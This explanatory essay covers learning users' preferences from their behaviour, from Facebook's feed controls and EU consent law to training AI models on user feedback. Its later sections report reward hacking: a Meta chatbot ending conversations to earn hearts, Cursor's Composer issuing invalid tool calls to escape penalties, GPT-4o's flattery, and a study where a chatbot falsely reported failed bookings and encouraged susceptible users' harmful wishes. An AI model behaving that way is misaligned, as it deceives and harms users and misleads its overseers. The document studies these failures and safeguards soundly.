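Meta's feed controls show how hard it can be to combine a user's answer with their later actions. In 2022, Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons to posts. Meta (2022) explained that the buttons gave it far less data than likes and other interactions, which number in the billions, but were valuable because people were saying directly what they wanted. Meta has since renamed the buttons "Interested" and "Not interested", according to an update to *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022).

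The controls that Meta announced in October 2026 go further. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how Facebook shows users a list of interests it has inferred from their actions. Users can remove topics, add new ones, or write what they want to see. Facebook may also ask follow-up questions about what someone liked or disliked in a post, according to *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (Сизов, 2026), a report on a Ukrainian news site.

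Showing users the list is useful because correcting a wrong guess is easier than describing one's tastes from scratch. But Meta combines these instructions with the signals it already had, and it isn't obvious what should happen when the two conflict. Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the reader loses interest, but the subject keeps appearing in the feed.

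Suppose, using invented figures, that the reader tells the feed to stop, and the system treats this as strong evidence and divides the odds that they want the subject by 20. If the odds were even before, they are now 1 to 20. The reader then watches three videos about the illness because they appear automatically, and the system triples the odds for each one. The odds are now 27 to 20 in favour, so the subject returns. Each step looks reasonable, but the reader's instruction has stopped working without their knowledge.

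Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user changes it, whatever they watch in the meantime. If the user only asks to see less of something, the system could still adapt to their behaviour. Keeping to the stated period seems right to me when someone asks to exclude a subject, because they have already told the system how to interpret their later clicks. It also avoids the problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people keep consuming things they would rather not be offered.

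Requests to see more of something are different, because people often lose interest without telling the software. Meta gives newly added interests extra weight only for a limited period, according to Hutchinson. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, users can post publicly to ask the algorithm for more or less of a subject. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* explains that the request expires after three days, so someone can follow a football tournament without filling their feed with football for months. But three days would be too short for someone who never wants to see videos about an illness again. If the software asked how long a request should last, it wouldn't have to guess.

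### Where the law requires an answer

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not let companies infer a person's consent to the use of their data from ambiguous behaviour. It defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes, through a statement or a "clear affirmative action".

Some websites used to display a notice saying that anyone who continued browsing accepted tracking, and Spain's regulator allowed this for a time. In 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, ruled it out in its guidelines on consent. The board wrote that scrolling or swiping through a page can never count as consent, because it is hard to distinguish from a user's other activity. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and they cannot withdraw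 it by scrolling.

The board's first reason applies the problem of multiple motives to consent law. Nearly everyone scrolls, whether or not they accept tracking, so scrolling is almost no evidence of whether they do. The EU's highest court had reasoned similarly in 2019 in a case about Planet49, a competition website that had ticked the consent box in advance. A user who left the tick in place might have agreed, or might never have noticed the box.

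But better statistics wouldn't solve the legal problem. Even if a company could predict with 99 percent accuracy which users would agree, the law would still require those users to do something that expresses consent.

The rule doesn't forbid companies to learn from scrolling. The GDPR allows some uses of personal data on other grounds, such as a company's legitimate interests, as long as people's rights don't outweigh those interests. A news site with a valid legal ground may use scrolling to estimate which articles someone likes, but it can't treat that scrolling as permission to track them. Trattner points out that the EU's Digital Services Act adds duties for recommender systems. Platforms covered by its Article 27 must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer a version that doesn't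 rely on profiling.

Recent reforms have focused on how often websites need to ask for consent. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows some low-risk cookies without consent, such as those that count visitors, if the site explains them and lets people object. It doesn't make scrolling a form of consent. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would also exempt some uses and keep the GDPR's definition of consent for the rest. People could set their choice once in their browser, which would send it to every site. Sites that still had to ask would have to let people refuse with a single click, and couldn't ask them again for the same purpose for at least six months.

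## Training on inferred preferences

A user can correct an assistant that misjudges them, but a mistake in training is harder to correct because it changes how the model behaves with everyone.

To train on an action, a company turns it into a reward, such as +1 when a user copies a response and −1 when they delete it. The reward is the same whatever the user's motive. A model can avoid the penalty for deletions by writing better responses, but also by writing responses so short that users don't bother to delete them. Researchers call the second case reward hacking, which means raising the training score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose.

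### Hearts for saying goodbye

At Meta, the trouble came directly from misreading users' motives. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot whose users could press and hold a response to give it a heart. About one response in a thousand received a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict which responses would get hearts, and used its predictions as part of the reward for new versions of the chatbot. The rest of the reward came from models that scored helpfulness and safety.

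Hearts seemed a sensible choice because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions also had a correlation of 0.95 with the real changes in hearts, though Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts.

The researchers then compared three versions in a randomised test with real users:

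| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. So the chatbot learned to end conversations. It answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

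The added farewells probably account for few of the extra hearts. Even if each one doubled a reply's chance of a heart, together they would explain less than a tenth of the 28 percent increase. Most of the increase presumably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone. The researchers therefore could not detect the problem from the number of hearts, and found it by reading conversations. They saw no reward hacking in the middle version, although its farewells had almost tripled.

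Hearts also created a conflict with safety because users seldom give them to justified refusals. Praise has a similar problem, since some users give it for harmful compliance. Removing some of the unsafe conversations from the training data made little difference, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to protect refusals.

### When to show a suggestion

Tab, a code-completion model, was the first model that the company behind the code editor Cursor trained on users' responses, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. A completion model has to decide whether to suggest anything, so its reward has to cover withheld suggestions as well as accepted and rejected ones.

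Suppose, with invented figures, that an accepted suggestion earns 2, a rejected one loses 1, and a withheld one earns nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, then:

Average reward for showing it = 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

The expected reward from a suggestion is positive only if p, the chance of acceptance, is more than one-third. Training will therefore teach the model to make suggestions only above that threshold, though nobody programmed it. Doubling the penalty for a rejection would raise the threshold to one-half. With no penalty, the model would do best by always suggesting something.

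The right threshold depends on how much of the programmer's time is at stake. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive it as follows:

Threshold = (time to read the suggestion + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after a rejection − time to edit it after an acceptance)

If reading takes 3 seconds, waiting 1, writing 30 and editing 10, the threshold is (3 + 1)/(30 − 10), or 20 percent. Below that, showing the suggestion takes more of the programmer's time than it saves on average. But these times are hard to predict, and the study's best model of reading time was hardly better than guessing the median every time. A company that picks the rewards by hand is therefore partly guessing what its users' time is worth.

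Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion also depends on their state of mind. In data from the researchers' earlier study of 21 programmers, a model predicted with 62 percent accuracy whether they would accept a suggestion. Its accuracy rose to 84 percent when it was also given their own reports of what they had been doing. A system can decide when to show a suggestion without distinguishing rejections caused by bad code from those caused by bad timing, but that distinction is necessary when the same rejections are used to train the model that writes the code.

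Withholding suggestions can also make a product look better than it is. Mozannar and colleagues tested their method on past data from 535 programmers, who had accepted 22.5 percent of the suggestions in the test set. The method could have hidden 53 percent of the suggestions, of which 91 percent would have been rejections. The acceptance rate would then have risen to 38 percent, but programmers would have accepted only 18 suggestions for every 22.5 they accepted before. (The paper gives a rate of 46 percent, but its formula subtracts too few of the hidden suggestions that programmers would have accepted.)

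GitHub reported a similar pattern in 2025 for a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. Its November release showed suggestions 24.5 percent less often, and the acceptance rate rose 26.5 percent. If that rate is a share of the suggestions shown, programmers accepted about 4 percent fewer suggestions overall. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they preferred this, but they may well have, since earlier users had complained of too many suggestions and the rate at which people hid them fell by a quarter.

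Rewarding acceptance also favours short suggestions. If each line of a seven-line function has a 90 percent chance of being right, the first line is right 90 percent of the time and the whole function only 48 percent. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut them off at every possible point, and used a model that predicts acceptance to choose the best length. When at least the first line was already written, the chosen length was within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems and was a single token for at least 40.

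GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. After users complained, GitHub also began to measure how many accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version trained by reinforcement learning then produced overly long completions padded with comments, so the developers added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

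### Composer's broken tool calls and missing edits

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. The company collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and checks the new version against a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because feedback on an old version may not apply to the current one, and training on outdated feedback can push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

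In a randomised test in 2026, edits by a new version of Composer stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest and hard to interpret. The new version was also 10.3 percent faster, which could have improved users' mood by itself. Edits can also persist because nobody has checked them. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, which is probably too soon to reflect a bug that appears the following week.

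Training also exposed two faults in the reward. One involved tool calls, which are the instructions Composer issues to read a file or run a command, for example. The developers had been discarding any example that contained an invalid tool call. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30 percent chance of completing a task. A real attempt scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call removes the example from training and avoids the penalty. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

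The other fault was that part of the reward depended on the code Composer wrote, with no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer therefore began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are often useful, but they take up the user's time, which the reward didn't include. However many questions Composer had asked, asking another still had a higher expected reward than making a risky edit. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until the developers noticed the drop on a chart and changed the reward.

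### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but it is still in doubt whether the reward does capture what users want.

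The developers' own example gives the claim little support, since they found the missing edits by monitoring Composer's behaviour. The extra questions may have annoyed users, but the reward was still rising.

A different Meta project provides better support. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained it mainly on paid annotators' judgments, using reward models that predicted which response people would find more engaging. One reward model rated version 12's responses above its predecessor's 71 percent of the time, an unusually high figure. But in a live test of version 12, engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent. This showed that the model had learned to produce responses that the reward model rated highly instead of ones that engaged users.

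The difference seems to come from what the company compares. In the character project, the company used users' behaviour to check a reward that came mostly from other sources. Meta's live test counted hearts, the same action that training had rewarded, so the version with the most obvious reward hacking got the best result. Users' behaviour can reveal reward hacking only if the hacking puts users off and the company measures something that shows this.

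### Flattery in GPT-4o

Some hacks please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update caused the model to flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Sycophancy is the usual term for an AI model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

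A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, but a user may give one because an answer is correct or because it agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while predicted thumbs-up ratings give them 5 and 9:

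| Weight on thumbs ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the weight passes one-third. This can happen without anyone deciding that flattery is good, and each reward may look reasonable when the developers test it separately.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

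Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* also reports that, according to four employees, users were more likely to return daily to the flattering version. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits might be a better guide to value than session length, but here they favoured the version that OpenAI had to withdraw.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced changes to training and to the model's standing instructions. In a later statement, the company said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the ratings are good. It also promised to test for flattery before release, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and consider a trial phase for volunteers.

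Thumbs ratings can't fully explain flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows several fully open models through every stage of training and finds that flattery arises mainly before the stage that uses people's preferences, while the models learn to predict text and to imitate example answers. But the evidence is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an early study that found flattery in models trained only to predict text, and a later attempt that failed to find it in OpenAI's models of that kind.

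OpenAI said only that user feedback probably amplified the shift, and these findings are compatible with that. A model may learn flattery from text, and thumbs ratings may then make it more common. But OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test that separates their effects, so it is unknown how much thumbs ratings contributed.

### Treating susceptible users differently

The GPT-4o update affected users widely enough for the problem to become obvious within days. A model that flattered only a few of them would be harder to catch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training for approval could produce one, using simulated users:

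1. A chatbot talks to thousands of users, each played by a language model.
2. The simulated users give its responses good or bad ratings.
3. Training makes well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely.
4. The new version talks to more users, and the cycle repeats until the ratings stop improving.

The chatbot was a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had already had safety training and behaved well in most of the conversations at first. It learned harmful behaviour in all four settings, often within a few cycles:

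| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the fault | To report bookings that had failed as successful |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | The user's enjoyment after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
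| Discussing politics | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

In these tests, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers then returned to the setting about personal problems and made most users reward sound advice instead. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while advising the others properly. It recognised the susceptible users from descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it could also use other cues.

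Suppose users give a rating of 1 when they get the response they prefer and 0 otherwise. Sound advice is what 98% of them prefer, while a susceptible 2% prefer something else. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98. One that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it prefers averages 1.00, so training favours it however small the susceptible group is. The same mechanism lets an assistant learn that one user likes bullet points and another doesn't.

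Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with 2 percent susceptible users. Adding safety examples improved the scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but with the faulty booking tool it led the chatbot to stop reporting false bookings and instead try to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

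Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems and decided what the simulated users would reward, so the results show what can happen but not how often. They found similar behaviour in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, but did not test with real users.

Later work with real users has found milder problems, such as Meta's farewells. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where dependent users might be more common. But Han and colleagues broke down the results by conversation topic, which wouldn't show whether a small group of users got worse advice. It is therefore still unclear whether deployed systems single out susceptible users.

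### Feedback loops

Training also creates a feedback loop, because it changes the evidence the company collects next. Users can only act on what the system shows them, and the system selects what to show based on the preferences it inferred earlier.

Suppose someone likes cookery and travel videos equally and clicks on 20 percent of the videos they are shown of each kind. A recommender that initially estimates that they prefer cookery might show them 90 cookery videos and 10 travel videos. They click on 18 cookery videos and 2 travel videos. If the recommender only counts clicks, it will estimate that they like cookery nine times as much, and may stop showing travel videos. Dividing the clicks by the number of videos shown would reveal the equal preference, but once travel videos stop appearing, no analysis of the log can recover it.

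Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated such loops using real purchases from Amazon and listening histories from Last.fm. Their simulated users sometimes followed recommendations and sometimes chose for themselves. The recommender learned from the results every month for two simulated years. The researchers measured how concentrated demand was on a scale from 0, where every item is equally popular, towards 1, where one item gets all the demand.

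In the Amazon data, following recommendations usually concentrated demand on items that were already popular. With one of the eight recommenders, the concentration score was 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. The effect was much weaker for music, so the strength of the feedback loop depends on the product as well as the algorithm.

Each simulated user's choices also became less varied over time, but this happened at every level of reliance on recommendations, so it shouldn't be attributed to following them. Even when the users chose for themselves, they picked mostly popular items and things they had chosen before, which may explain part of the narrowing.

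Chatbots have a similar loop, because each new version changes the conversations the next one learns from. Nie and colleagues found that a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 73 percent of comparisons from its own period, but on only 56 to 58 percent of those from the next three months. On annotators' live chats, its accuracy fell from 61 percent to about chance. A company therefore has to keep collecting feedback, but the new feedback is a response to the model that the last round of training produced. Users who try to steer an algorithm add another loop, because they act on their own guesses about it.

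### Safeguards

A company can start by weighting each action by how certain its meaning is. The table does this for the earlier example of 1,000 paragraphs, using the rate of dislike in each group as the penalty instead of charging 1 for every deletion:

| What the user did | Paragraphs | Penalty for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted without copying | 298 | 0.77 | about 228 |
| Copied, then deleted | 117 | 0.10 | about 12 |
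| Left in place | 585 | 0.10 | about 60 |

The penalties total 300, the number of paragraphs that users disliked. A penalty of 1 for every deletion would bring the total to 415, including 175 for paragraphs users had no objection to. But the rates can change once training begins. A model that ended every paragraph with a reminder to copy it would receive smaller penalties without writing any better, so the company has to measure the rates again for each new version.

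Nie and colleagues gave users' actions a secondary role because the actions were so noisy. They tried predicting hearts, thumbs ratings and written feedback, but ended up using only thumbs-up ratings and whether the user continued within ten minutes. They used these two signals only to help select training examples.

They also tested whether uncertain labels are worth keeping. Three annotators judged the same pairs of responses. When tested on pairs where all three agreed, a reward model trained on one random annotator's choice for each pair was 71 percent accurate, the same as one trained only on unanimous choices. But when the models were tested on single annotators' choices, training seemed to have barely improved them. Labels can therefore be good enough to train on but too noisy to show whether the training worked. This applies when errors mostly cancel out, but more data won't remove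 the bias from a consistent second motive, such as giving a heart to say goodbye.

Showing users some items at random prevents a feedback loop from closing completely. The video service could reserve a few places for randomly chosen subjects and record the probability of each choice. A completion model could occasionally show a suggestion that falls below its threshold. Otherwise, the company won't find out if programmers begin to accept such suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a filter trained on too little data could hide useful suggestions, and showing some of the hidden ones would be one way to detect this. Some users will get worse results, so the random choices should be few and come only from options that are safe to show.

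Companies also need to compare the reward with what users report when asked directly. The timing and wording of the question matter. A user who has just heard that their flight is booked will say that the assistant helped, but may say otherwise at the airport if there is a problem with the booking. People who enjoy flattery may rate a flattering answer highly, but could respond differently if asked whether the advice turned out to be right. The company should survey a random sample of users and keep their answers out of training, because the survey is no longer an independent check if the model is rewarded for good survey answers.

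The last safeguard is to watch for shifts in the behaviour that training rewards. For Composer, this meant tracking how often it edited code. Nie and colleagues track response length, lists, emojis and stock phrases, and compare them between preferred and rejected responses. They also treat it as a warning if a reward model prefers a new version to the old one more than 65 percent of the time. That limit comes from only a handful of releases, so other companies would need to find their own.

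Emoji use jumped in both version 11 of the character model, which did very well with users, and version 12, which did not. A shift like this isn't always a fault, so someone still has to read the conversations and decide whether it is an improvement.

Averages can also hide a serious problem. If half of the replies to a susceptible 2 percent of users become harmful, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point. Monitoring therefore has to compare replies to different kinds of user, in conversations like those used for training. A general test may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, and outsiders seldom have access to the training conversations, so usually only the company can run this check.
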